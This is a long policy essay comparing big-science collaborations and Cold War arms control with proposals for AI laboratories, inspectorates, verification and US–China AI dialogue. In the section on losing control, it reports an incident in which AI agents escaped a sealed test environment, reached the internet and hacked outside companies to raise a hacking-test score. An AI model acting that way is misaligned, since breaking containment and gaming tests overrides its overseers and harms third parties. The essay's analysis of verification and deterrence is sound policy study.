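ITER goes back to the Geneva summit of November 1985, when Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to encourage international cooperation on magnetic fusion. The White House issued a fact sheet, *Magnetic Fusion Research* (1985), to explain the subject to reporters. The Los Angeles Times' *Agreements Reported on 5 Relatively Minor Issues* listed fusion together with a communication link meant to stop Soviet pilots from shooting down another airliner. The summit was mainly about nuclear weapons, on which the two leaders settled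 very little, and they probably took up fusion partly because it was a safer subject.

Seven parties signed the ITER agreement in 2006: China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's nuclear energy community. The agreement (European Union, 2006) contains precautions similar to CERN's. Members may use what they receive from the project only for peaceful purposes, and no member has to transfer anything its own export controls forbid.

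Russia is still a full member of ITER. The European Union has sanctioned Moscow but relies on Russian expertise and technology for the project, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026). Russia holds a 9.1% share, and its engineers work beside Europeans at the site, according to Harici's *Russia stays in ITER nuclear fusion project despite EU sanctions*. The relationship has grown. In June 2026 ITER's director-general, Pietro Barabaschi, went to St Petersburg to sign an agreement on joint research and training with the Kurchatov Institute, the centre of Soviet fusion research, ITER (2026) reported. Russia's science minister toured the construction site in July. In December Barabaschi's deputy for science, Alain Bécoulet, told a reporter in St Petersburg that the project could not go ahead without Russia, according to the Russian online newspaper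 Век, in *Россия обеспечивает более 9% стоимости реактора ИТЭР и поставляет уникальные компоненты* (2026).

CERN dropped Russia and ITER kept it, the opposite of what we would expect if military value decided who took part. Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation, produces much of Russia's contribution to ITER, and RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier* argues that Europe should treat the company as part of the Russian war effort. One of its examples is the Chepetsk Mechanical Plant in Glazov, which Ukrainian intelligence names as a producer of armour-piercing shells. Rosatom also set up production of superconductors for ITER's magnets in Glazov. *Why Russia still cooperates with Europeans in the nuclear sector* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet European Pravda, complains that Russia takes part in sensitive projects as though they had nothing to do with the war.

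Law and dependence explain the difference better. Russia worked with CERN as a non-member, under an agreement that the council could decline to renew. At ITER it is a party to a treaty that has no procedure for expelling anyone. KSE Institute's *International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor* (2025) records that the European Union's energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen, confirmed to members of the European Parliament in July 2025 that Russia could not be excluded. Any party except the European host may withdraw after ten years, but it still owes its contribution to construction costs. ITER also needs parts that Russia makes. Teodorescu Måwe, a critic of Russia, concedes in the parliamentary question *Russia's involvement in ITER* (2025) that nobody could exclude one party without endangering the whole project. The war has still caused friction. In an interview carried by SpaceWar in October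 2024, Barabaschi mentioned trouble with administration and with shipping components.

### The space station, with Russia and without China

Countries cooperate on the International Space Station even though rockets that carry astronauts are closely related to missiles that carry warheads. Russia's Soyuz launcher, which takes crews to the station, descends from the R-7, the first intercontinental ballistic missile. Military sensitivity therefore does not always rule out cooperation.

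The United States brought Russia into its space station programme in 1993 partly for security reasons. The collapse of the Soviet Union had left thousands of rocket engineers with little or no pay, and American officials worried about who might hire them. In late 1992 the Russian authorities stopped dozens of missile specialists at a Moscow airport who were about to leave for North Korea. The United States was also trying to stop Russia from selling India advanced rocket engines and the technology to make them.

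The two governments settled these matters together in 1993. Russia agreed to keep the engine technology out of the Indian sale and to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among states to restrain missile exports. The United States agreed to pay Russia $400 million for joint work, including flights to the Russian station Mir, and that December the existing partners invited Russia into the new station. Washington made the deal partly to restrain Russia's missile technology exports, but it also had reasons to want Russia's help with the station. The American programme was late and over budget, the House of Representatives had come within one vote of cancelling it in June 1993, and Russia had more experience of long space flights than any other country.

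The United States got only some of the help against missile proliferation that it wanted from its space station partnership with Russia. Russian organisations kept helping Iran's missile programme through the 1990s, and in 2000 Congress barred NASA from making certain payments to Russia for the station unless the president could report that Moscow was working to prevent such help. Congress relaxed the ban in 2005, because the space shuttle was nearing retirement and NASA would need seats on Soyuz. By then the United States could not easily withhold the payments without grounding its own astronauts.

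By contrast, US law has restricted NASA's cooperation with China since 2011. That year Frank Wolf, the Republican congressman who chaired the subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, added a clause to a spending law that forbids NASA to use its funds for bilateral cooperation with the Chinese government or Chinese-owned companies unless Congress specifically authorises it. Wolf objected to Chinese espionage and to China's human rights record. Congress has repeated the clause, known as the Wolf Amendment, in later spending laws, and now also lets NASA proceed if it certifies that the activity carries no risk of passing on sensitive technology. China had never been a partner in the International Space Station, and the law made a later invitation very unlikely. China built its own station, Tiangong, and has kept crews aboard continuously since 2022.

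The technology was the same in both cases, so its military sensitivity alone cannot explain why Washington welcomed Russia and shut out China. Timing was part of the reason, since Russia in 1993 was weak and fairly friendly and China in 2011 was neither. China also had more to learn. Russia already built excellent missiles, and American engineers could teach it little that would make them more dangerous. But when American satellite companies advised China in the 1990s on why some of its rockets had failed, a congressional committee concluded in 1999 that the advice had helped make Chinese rockets more reliable, including for military use. Washington also saw a danger that Russian engineers might work for someone worse if Russia were left out, and it saw no equivalent danger in leaving out China.

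The station partnership with Russia has survived a Russian weapons test and the invasion of Ukraine. In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in the test, and the debris forced the station's crew, including two Russians, to take shelter. After the invasion, NASA and Roscosmos began flying each other's astronauts under a new seat exchange. In the last round of extensions, in 2023, Russia committed to the station until 2028 and the other partners until 2030. As at ITER, leaving is hard, because Russian engines raise the station's orbit and the American side supplies much of its electricity.

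### Whether low sensitivity was necessary or sufficient

The table sets out the five relationships. The middle column is a rough judgement, and reasonable people could move an entry up or down.

| Relationship | Military value of the technology | Present state |
|---|---|---|
| CERN and Russia | Very low | CERN ended it in November 2024 |
| ITER and Russia | Low to moderate | Continues |
| United States and China within ITER | Low to moderate | Continues |
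| United States and Russia on the space station | High | Continues |
| NASA and China | High | American law forbids most of it |

Low security stakes did not guarantee cooperation. CERN has the least military value of the three projects, yet it is one of the two that states have closed to some countries. Low stakes were not strictly necessary either, since the space station brought together former enemies whose contributions grew out of their missile programmes. Rivals' willingness to work together also varies by project. The United States and China are both members of ITER, although American law keeps their space agencies apart.

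Five relationships make a weak test, however, and the sample is biased in the optimists' favour because it leaves out joint projects that rivals thought too sensitive to propose. If high sensitivity prevented nine out of ten such projects, a list of famous projects would include only the one that went ahead.

A sceptic can also fall back on a good, narrower argument that partners may be able to cooperate in even a very sensitive field if they don't have to show each other the sensitive parts. The space station fits this well. Each partner built its own modules at home and joined them to the others at agreed connections, and a Russian cosmonaut could live in an American module without learning how to build American missiles. The partners' 1998 agreement excuses each of them from transferring data or goods against its national laws. The ITER agreement does much the same, and CERN's security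 exemption has the same effect, so a partner in any of the three projects can keep its secrets and still take part.

None of the five relationships refutes this narrower premise. It is also a much stronger objection to a joint AI verifier than the original premise, because verification is the one kind of joint work in which partners cannot be free to withhold whatever they like.

### Contributing and hiding

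Partners in a joint laboratory contribute to a product that they can all inspect. If Russia ships ITER a faulty magnet, engineers at the site can test it and find the fault. Russia also has little reason to send one, because it wants the machine to work. Nobody at ITER needs to know what Russia's other laboratories are doing. The agreement expressly leaves members free to use independently developed technology for their own purposes, so a secret Russian fusion reactor would not violate it.

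The central problem for an AI treaty is detecting the equivalent of a secret reactor, a forbidden model that a state is training and trying to hide. If negotiators copied CERN's exemption and let each state withhold any information it considered sensitive, a state hiding such a model would use the exemption just as an honest state would use it to protect trade secrets, and inspectors would see the same refusal in both cases.

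Partners in a verifier also have different motives from partners in big science. Everyone who pays for a particle accelerator wants it to be as good as possible, so engineers report the weaknesses they find. Each state that helps build a verifier wants it to work well on the other side, but a state that plans to cheat wants it to fail at home and may order its engineers not to report weaknesses.

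The verifier is the easier case in one respect. A joint laboratory shares its results with all the partners, so those results have to be harmless, whereas a joint verifier would release only a verdict, which is no use for building weapons. Its inputs are the dangerous part, and big science offers little guidance on handling them because its partners mostly kept dangerous things out.

### Proposals for a shared AI laboratory

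Some people who call for a "CERN for AI" want a public laboratory to catch up with private companies, some want an institute for safety research, and others want to merge the leading AI projects into one.

Miles Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, makes a careful case for a merger. Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, proposes that a small but growing coalition of companies and countries develop advanced AI together for civilian use. The partners would first build highly secure chips and data centres. They would then work on safety and agree on a plan for going further, and only after that would they build AI well beyond human ability and distribute its benefits around the world. He gives three reasons:

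- Everyone bears the risks of such AI, so everyone deserves some say in it and some of the benefit.
- The best security and safety engineers are scattered, and each of them now helps only one project.
- A project far ahead of its competitors could afford to slow down when something looked unsafe.

He puts security first because he expects that thieves would otherwise take whatever the partners pooled.

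This order of work shows how far the plan is from CERN, which has to publish what it finds. Brundage's project would have to guard its main product against the best spies in the world. He suggests dividing knowledge of the algorithms among the staff so that a defector could take only part of it, but admits that too much division might make it impossible for outsiders to trust the project. The most serious difficulty is what to do about China. If China stays out, Beijing will see a coalition of its rivals trying to build an unbeatable lead, whatever the coalition says about global benefit. If China joins, the project will have to protect the divided knowledge from a member government with its own people on the staff. Either way, the secure chips and data centres of his first stage would be useful to a joint verifier. Brundage expects that better security features on chips would widen the range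 of deals that states could negotiate.

Chatham House discusses a more modest version, an institute that would study AI safety and leave the building of advanced AI to others. It would produce things that companies have little reason to supply, such as reliability tests and tools for auditors. Supporters such as the computer scientist Gary Marcus think it could do more than any one firm or nation, and it might attract researchers who would rather not work for a technology company. Such an institute seems more acceptable to rivals because it would not give anyone a weapon.

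The institute's weakness is that it would have to study other people's models. Chatham House points out that it would depend on companies to share designs and data they want to keep secret, and that some kinds of testing might require a copy of the model. CERN never had this problem because it owns its accelerators. The institute would be doing much of an inspector's job when it asked for access to secret systems, but it would have no treaty giving it the right to enter.

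Goldstein and Salib, who propose the boldest of these plans, a joint US–China laboratory, think arms control is the wrong approach to AI. A state that gives up missiles can spend the money on hospitals, they argue, but a state that gives up advanced AI loses the medical and economic advances it would have brought. They point out that copying a model costs almost nothing, so both countries could have the best one, and if they always did, neither could use AI to dominate the other. A promise to share would not be credible on its own, since either side could secretly develop a better model and hand over an inferior one. Goldstein and Salib would therefore combine a leading company from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into the best laboratory in the world. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and each would receive its own version of the resulting model and roughly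 half of the computing power for running it.

The objection to sharing applies to the joint laboratory too. Goldstein and Salib say that both countries can feel secure so long as the laboratory remains at the frontier. But Washington would need a way to know that it was still there. China could send good researchers to the laboratory, bring home what they learned, and add a few improvements at a secret site. America could do the same. Someone would also have to count each country's chips to check that computing power was divided equally.

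The laboratory would still change the bargain, and partly for the better. A cheat would gain less, because its rival would never fall behind the joint model. In the invented example used earlier with Coe and Vaynman's condition, halving the prize for successful cheating lowers the share of attempts that a state must detect from 33% to 5%. But the laboratory would also teach each side everything it needed for a secret project. If that raised the chance that an attempt succeeds within one period from 10% to 30%, the necessary detection rate would be

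[(0.99 × 0.3 × 25 − 1) / (0.99 × 10) − 0.3] / 0.7 ≈ 0.50

or about 50%, which is worse than having no laboratory at all. Nobody knows the real numbers. The example does show that a joint laboratory could increase the need for verification, and that it would be rash to count on the laboratory as a substitute.

### The case for an inspectorate

Others prefer an inspectorate, usually modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have both called for something like it.

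1. The main danger comes from what the leading developers may do, and another laboratory does not stop them from doing it.
2. A new public laboratory would probably lag behind those developers, so it could not set the pace for them.
3. A merger of all the leading developers would solve this, but companies and governments are very unlikely to agree to one.
4. Governments can agree on limits without merging anything, and limits need someone to check them.
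5. Therefore governments should agree on limits and create an inspectorate.

The second premise holds for a laboratory that starts from nothing, but not for Goldstein and Salib's, which would begin with two of the best companies. The first and fourth seem right. Goldstein and Salib's point about lost benefits is a good objection to a ban on advanced AI, but a much weaker one to narrower limits. For example, medicine and industry would lose little from a rule against training models on instructions for making pathogens.

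The nuclear record does not really support some advocates' further claim that history favours this order, with the rules first and the institution afterwards. The International Atomic Energy Agency opened in 1957, eleven years before states began to sign the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, and at first its job was as much to spread civilian nuclear technology as to check on it.

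The hardest problem for an inspectorate is that inspections would expose the hosts' secrets. Big science was able to avoid this problem, and hosts of AI inspections would get no accelerator or space station in return. International staff would help a little. CERN's convention forbids its staff to take instructions from any government, and an AI inspectorate could adopt the same rule, but its inspectors would still know the secrets they had seen.

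## Mutual vulnerability

A government will let foreign inspectors near its best AI only if it thinks the alternative is worse. For much of the Cold War, the alternative was an arms race that neither superpower could win safely, which is the usual explanation for why both accepted limits on their weapons. Scholars call this condition mutual vulnerability, meaning that each side could suffer grave harm and neither can remove the danger alone.

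High stakes, shared risk and equal strength can each exist without mutual vulnerability. A state that expects to win a race for a decisive weapon has a great deal at stake, but it could escape the danger by winning. An asteroid would threaten every country, yet a country that could deflect it alone would not need a treaty. In 1914 the European alliances were fairly evenly matched, and general staffs on both sides still planned for quick victories.

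Very unequal states, however, can still be vulnerable to each other. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, later recalled that the United States had about 5,000 strategic warheads at the time and the Soviet Union about 300. He said that he and Kennedy still never considered striking first, because tens of Soviet weapons would have survived to hit the United States.

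Vulnerability reduces what a state gives up by agreeing to hold back, because a state that doubts it can win safely expects to gain less from racing. Suppose a safe victory is worth 100 to a state, a race that goes wrong is worth −50, and an agreement that both sides keep is worth 20. If the state puts its chance of a safe victory at 80%, it values the race at 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 = 70, so it gives up 50 by holding back. At 50%, the race is worth 25 and the state gives up only 5. At 30%, the race is worth −5, and the state does better with the agreement. The break-even point is about 47%.

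Both states have to be below that point, because a confident state will refuse however frightened the other is. Their decisions also depend on what leaders believe about the race, which may be wrong. A state that doubts it could win an open race may still hope to win a secret one, so even two very frightened governments will want some way to check on each other.

### From the Baruch Plan to the test ban

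In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had sent to the United Nations, told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead". He proposed an international authority that would own or control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, from the uranium mine onwards. Its inspectors could go into any country, and no state could use a veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the authority was working.

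The United States had about nine bombs that summer and the Soviet Union had none. Under the plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and ended its bomb project while the United States still had its weapons and the people who knew how to make them. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, instead proposed banning and destroying all bombs first and introducing controls later. The United States refused to give up its monopoly in return for a promise of later controls. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission voted 10 to 0 for the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan got no further.

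Everyone involved thought the stakes were enormous, so the Baruch Plan's failure is strong evidence against the claim that high stakes are enough to produce agreement. It is weaker evidence that the plan failed for lack of mutual vulnerability, because other conditions were missing too. The two governments were already quarrelling over Germany and eastern Europe, Stalin was not going to let foreigners move freely around his country, and there were no satellites to monitor compliance instead. But American confidence that the monopoly would last probably mattered. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as twenty years to catch up. It tested a bomb in August 1949, three years after Baruch's speech.

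By October 1962 each superpower could destroy cities in the other's homeland. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teleprinter link, the hotline. In August they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

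The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 seems to have sped up both agreements, but it was not the only cause. Talks on a test ban had begun in 1958, and public anger about radioactive fallout went back further. The crisis also pushed the Soviet Union to arm. A Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American counterpart that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again, and a huge Soviet missile build-up followed.

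Both agreements required little of either side. The teleprinter link gave away no secrets, and under the partial test ban each side could detect most forbidden tests from outside the other's territory and keep testing underground. The complete ban failed in the same year, between the same leaders and under the same nuclear threat. The main difference was that it needed inspectors on the ground. Fear was enough to bring the superpowers to the two limited agreements, but not to make them accept those inspections.

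### Parity or satellites

In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the superpowers freeze the number and characteristics of their strategic missiles, bombers and defences, but Moscow refused. In May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed two agreements from SALT I. One froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years. The other, the ABM Treaty, allowed each country only two sites for shooting missiles down, with no more than 100 interceptors at each.

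The usual explanation of the change is parity. In 1964 the United States had roughly four times as many intercontinental missiles as the Soviet Union, and a freeze would have made that lead permanent. By 1972 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 intercontinental missile launchers, including those under construction, and the United States had 1,054, though the United States still had more bombers and warheads. Neither country could hope to disarm the other, and each could accept a freeze without accepting inferiority.

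Coe and Vaynman credit satellites instead, and the scope of the two proposals supports them. Johnson's freeze would have covered the characteristics of missiles, and the Americans wanted inspectors at production plants. SALT I covered silos and the launch tubes on submarines, which satellites could photograph or watch under construction, and both states promised not to interfere with each other's satellites. The agreement left out what satellites could not see. By 1970 the Americans were fitting several warheads to a single missile, each aimed at a different target, and satellites could not count the warheads inside a nose cone. Washington offered to ban such missiles if inspectors could check, Moscow offered a ban without inspectors, and neither accepted the other's offer. But the Americans were also years ahead in this technology, so a lack of parity could explain the failure equally well.

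The timing fits the satellite explanation less well. American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960, so by 1964 the United States could already count silos fairly accurately. Soviet photographic satellites had been flying since 1962. Both countries' cameras improved greatly before 1972, but even with perfect monitoring, a freeze at a four-to-one disadvantage would have been a bad deal for the Soviet Union.

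| Proposal | Could each ruin the other? | Rough parity? | Could each side check from outside? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | No | No | No | Failed |
| Hotline, 1963 | Yes | No | Nothing to check | Agreed |
| Partial test ban, 1963 | Yes | No | Mostly | Agreed |
| Complete test ban, 1963 | Yes | No | No | Failed |
| Freeze on strategic arms, 1964 | Yes | No | In part | Failed |
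| SALT I and ABM Treaty, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Agreed |

Parity cannot have been necessary for every agreement, because the hotline and the partial test ban came when America was far ahead. It probably matters for agreements that limit how much each side may have, since a freeze keeps the weaker state weak, while a hotline does not put it at a disadvantage. The ability to check compliance from outside fits the cases in the table better, since it was present for every agreement that needed checking. We can't conclude much more from six cases, five of them between the same two governments within ten years.

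The ABM Treaty is the nearest thing to a law requiring two states to stay vulnerable to each other. It also shows how much such an agreement depends on what governments believe about defence. When Johnson and McNamara proposed limits on defences to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, he replied that defending one's people was moral and that offensive weapons were the ones to worry about. The Soviet Union was no less vulnerable then than in 1972, when it signed the treaty. In between, both governments seem to have come to believe that an attacker could overwhelm any defence more cheaply than a defender could improve it, so they would lose little by giving defences up.

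Mutual vulnerability is also not enough to keep a treaty in force. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 even though each country could still destroy the other.

### Sabotage as a shared weakness

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that AI already makes rivals vulnerable to each other. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang now leads AI at Meta. Their reasoning, which Hendrycks and his colleague Khoja restated in reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), runs roughly as follows.

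1. A state that alone possessed superintelligence could invent new weapons so quickly that it might dominate every other state, nuclear powers included.
2. Its rivals could not rely on a promise that it would use the technology peacefully.
3. They would therefore rather wreck its project than let it succeed.
4. They are able to wreck it.
5. So no state can expect to finish such a project undisturbed, and each has a reason to hold back or negotiate.

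The fourth premise seems the most solid, at least for now. Leading AI projects need data centres so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. Hendrycks and Khoja say that security at most laboratories is lax and that a powerful state could interrupt the supply of the best chips for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would take time and effort that a company racing its rivals would rather spend on its models.

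Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation and succeeds when nobody attacks, whereas MAIM relies on pre-emption, in which a rival disables the project before it can succeed, whether or not anyone has attacked first. Hendrycks and Khoja compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme by force. The comparison is awkward for a theory of mutual vulnerability, because Iran could not do the same to the United States. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) also mentions in passing that the United States and Iran had been at war by September 2026.

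Critics have disputed nearly every step of this argument. Iskander Rehman of RAND and colleagues argue that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having a rival destroy it, so the threat may not deter. David Abecassis makes a similar point and adds that AI systems improving their own successors might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before a rival could respond. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either America or China could get decisively ahead, since the two are probably only months apart. Jason Ross Arnold worries that states have a poor view of each other's progress, so a sudden jump could surprise them.

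Hendrycks and Khoja answer that bad information and sudden jumps make any race for superintelligence dangerous, whatever one thinks of their theory. They expect self-improvement to take months or years, which would leave time to act. They also say that threats can be useful even if they don't stop a project. Rivals could begin with minor sabotage and escalate, and could reserve their worst threats for the riskiest methods, especially handing AI research over to AI entirely. They could also force a reckless state to spend money on defence that it would have spent on research.

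That is a fair answer, but it weakens the original claim, since a tax on racing is much less than a condition in which nobody can win. The point about halting is also stronger than they allow. In the Cold War, a state could avoid risking its cities by not striking first. Here, a state that halts gives up the same project it would risk losing to sabotage, so it may as well press on unless it fears something worse.

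Projects may also become harder to disable. If developers protected them well against hackers and other saboteurs, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes, a situation that *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "dangerously unstable". Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid hardening their projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. But companies have good reason to defend their computers against thieves, and many of the same defences keep saboteurs out. To stay vulnerable on purpose, the two countries would need a treaty limiting the defences of data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences, and nobody has drafted one.

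MAIM's supporters include verification in their plan. They suggest checks on chip locations and AI-assisted inspections of data centres, and they expect deterrence to give states a reason to accept them. A joint AI verifier might well calm a rival that was about to strike because it wrongly believed a project existed. But it could also make a strike easier. Daley notes that a monitor of large training runs might learn where a country's computing bottlenecks are, which is information a saboteur could use.

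### Losing control

The risk of losing control of AI might do more to create mutual vulnerability than the threat of attack. If a state could lose control of its own superintelligence, as Katzke and Futerman fear, it could win the race and still be harmed. A state that stopped alone would still be at risk from a rival's runaway system. The two sides would therefore be mutually vulnerable even if one were well ahead and its data centres were safe from attack.

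Until recently this was mostly a matter of argument. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken out of a sealed testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to score higher on a test of hacking skill, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has long championed fast progress, said that the incident had made the company pause its training and that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

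A week later more than a thousand employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The letter warns that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. It says that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

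The letter's signatories want the tools to slow down in case that ever becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026), but the letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. This makes the letter easier to sign, but weaker evidence of what the signatories would accept. A chief scientist who thinks the tools should exist may still disagree with colleagues about when to use them.

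The letter matters to the Cold War comparison mainly as evidence that people who build these systems doubt they can always control them. Governments on both sides have to share that doubt before it changes a bargain. The best-known signatories work for American companies, and they addressed their request to Washington. The Cuban missile crisis frightened both Kennedy and Khrushchev within the same two weeks. The escape of an American company's agents, which did limited damage to other companies, is a much weaker shock, and a Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the Americans should be more careful.

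### Why a leader might refuse

The prospect of AI doing AI research frightens the letter's signatories, but it could also make a government race harder, because a small lead might grow into a permanent one. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei's remark that a country could turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage" in this way. A government that believes it can escape vulnerability is in Baruch's position rather than Brezhnev's.

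Daley applies this to the agreement he imagines, under which both countries declare their large training runs but neither has to limit its AI. Such a bargain makes sense if both expect development to continue, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and a surprise would set off an emergency mobilisation whose harms outweigh the benefits of secrecy. But "verification cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists," he writes. If a lead could be decisive, the country ahead would have no reason to declare its training runs, even though the country behind would welcome the warning.

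Suppose, using the invented figures above, that a leader has an 80% chance of finishing first. If it doesn't fear losing control or sabotage, its chance of a safe victory is also 80%, and it will race. If it thinks there is a 30% chance that it would lose control, its chance of a safe victory falls to 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%, which is still above the break-even point of 47%. A further 30% chance that a rival disables the project lowers it to about 39%, and the leader now prefers an agreement. But this result depends on counting a wrecked project as a disaster worth −50. If sabotage merely leaves the leader where it started, at 0, the race is worth 0.7 × (0.56 × 100 − 0.44 × 50), or about 24, compared with 20 for an agreement, so the leader would race again and Rehman's objection can determine its choice.

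The size of the American lead, and how long it would last, therefore matter for arms control as well as for technology. In April 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that American AI was only three to six months ahead of China's, the Miami Herald reported. The next month he said he did not think there would be any talks on AI if China were ahead, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. He said the United States would write its own best practices and values into the rules and then "roll those out to the world".

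Bessent may be right that a lead gives Washington leverage, but that leverage is what many Chinese officials distrust about arms control. Tong Zhao, a specialist in Chinese nuclear policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has described in several studies how many in Beijing see arms control as part of a power struggle, in which the stronger state offers rules that preserve its advantage. A weaker state that accepts them early may be stuck in second place, and openness is riskier for it because secrecy helps protect a small arsenal. It therefore makes sense for the weaker state to build up first and negotiate later. Zhao traces some of China's recent nuclear expansion to a belief that a larger arsenal will make Washington treat China with more respect and accept its rise.

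The two governments do not agree that they are vulnerable to each other's nuclear weapons. Chinese experts have long wanted Washington to acknowledge that the vulnerability is mutual, and American administrations have avoided doing so, partly for fear of alarming allies in Asia. On AI, a Chinese official who thought like Gromyko would see any cap on training as an American attempt to freeze its lead. An official who expected China to catch up soon would have even less reason to sign. Either side may therefore refuse a deal because of the gap between them, even if both would be safer with one.

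Neither refusal is inevitable. The Soviet Union accepted the partial test ban although it was far behind, because the treaty did not limit the size of its arsenal. An AI agreement that banned particular dangerous practices might be acceptable for the same reason. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a research organisation in Washington, takes this approach in its 2026 response to the employees' letter. IFP proposes that experts identify which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. Developers that crossed a threshold would have incentives to shift people and computers to safety work or to applying existing AI.

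### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

As in 1963, the two governments began with a way to talk. On 20 September 2026, after meeting the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York, Bessent said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. President Trump had resisted calls to slow AI down, arguing that this would help China catch up, as Sedensky noted in *Bessent* (2026). China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

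At their summit in Washington that week, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for incidents. Berkowitz noted that nobody had said what kind of incident would justify using the channel (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to ABC News, China's foreign ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications.

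Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that these are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They are voluntary steps that make rivals less opaque to each other and accidents less likely to escalate. They do not restrain either country's AI, change the balance between the two, or include verification or enforcement. They are worth having as confidence-building measures, and her classification fits the Cold War pattern, in which the least demanding agreement came early and did not depend on parity.

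In early November Bessent told the National Committee on US–China Relations that the two sides would exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and would warn each other of serious incidents. He did not commit to slowing development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). As of 17 November, the exchange planned for that month had not yet happened, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, EconoTimes reported in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). By contrast, the 1963 hotline agreement had an annex specifying the cable route and the teleprinters.

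Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not take major military action on its own. This goes further than Xi's 2024 agreement with President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But an outsider can hardly tell whether an officer made a decision or approved a machine's choice in two seconds. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

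The United States and China kept competing over AI around the time of the meeting. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

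If the United States and China did want to check a limit on AI, the tools for doing so would not be ready. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the state of the work from the point of view of a company that hopes to supply those tools. Amodo is building a pilot system on a single rack of chips. The system repeats parts of a computation to confirm what the rack was doing. Another firm, Lucid Computing, lets a government-funded team try to defeat its monitoring equipment. IFP wants a consortium, led jointly by a government agency and industry, to coordinate construction of a fully verifiable data centre, and it wants the American government to use the new dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It also recommends tighter chip controls to lengthen the American lead, which it says would provide time and leverage. Officials in Beijing who share the outlook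 Zhao describes will probably read these recommendations together, as another offer from the stronger party.

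## Reciprocity

Mutual vulnerability may give two governments a reason to want an agreement, but no court or police force will make them keep it. They have to enforce it themselves, mostly through reciprocity, in which each side offers restraint, access or resources on condition that the other does the same, and withdraws them if the other stops. Shared laboratories and arms treaties both depend on reciprocity, but laboratory partners exchange very different things from treaty partners.

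In *Reciprocity in International Relations*, Keohane (1986) distinguished specific from diffuse reciprocity. Under specific reciprocity, particular partners exchange things of equal value, as when two countries each scrap a hundred missiles. Under diffuse reciprocity, nobody tracks exactly who has given what, a state may return a favour to the group instead of to whoever helped it, and a sense of obligation matters more. Specific reciprocity can trap partners in a cycle of retaliation, while diffuse reciprocity makes it easy for one of them to take advantage of the others. Rivals who don't expect favours to be returned usually insist on specific reciprocity.

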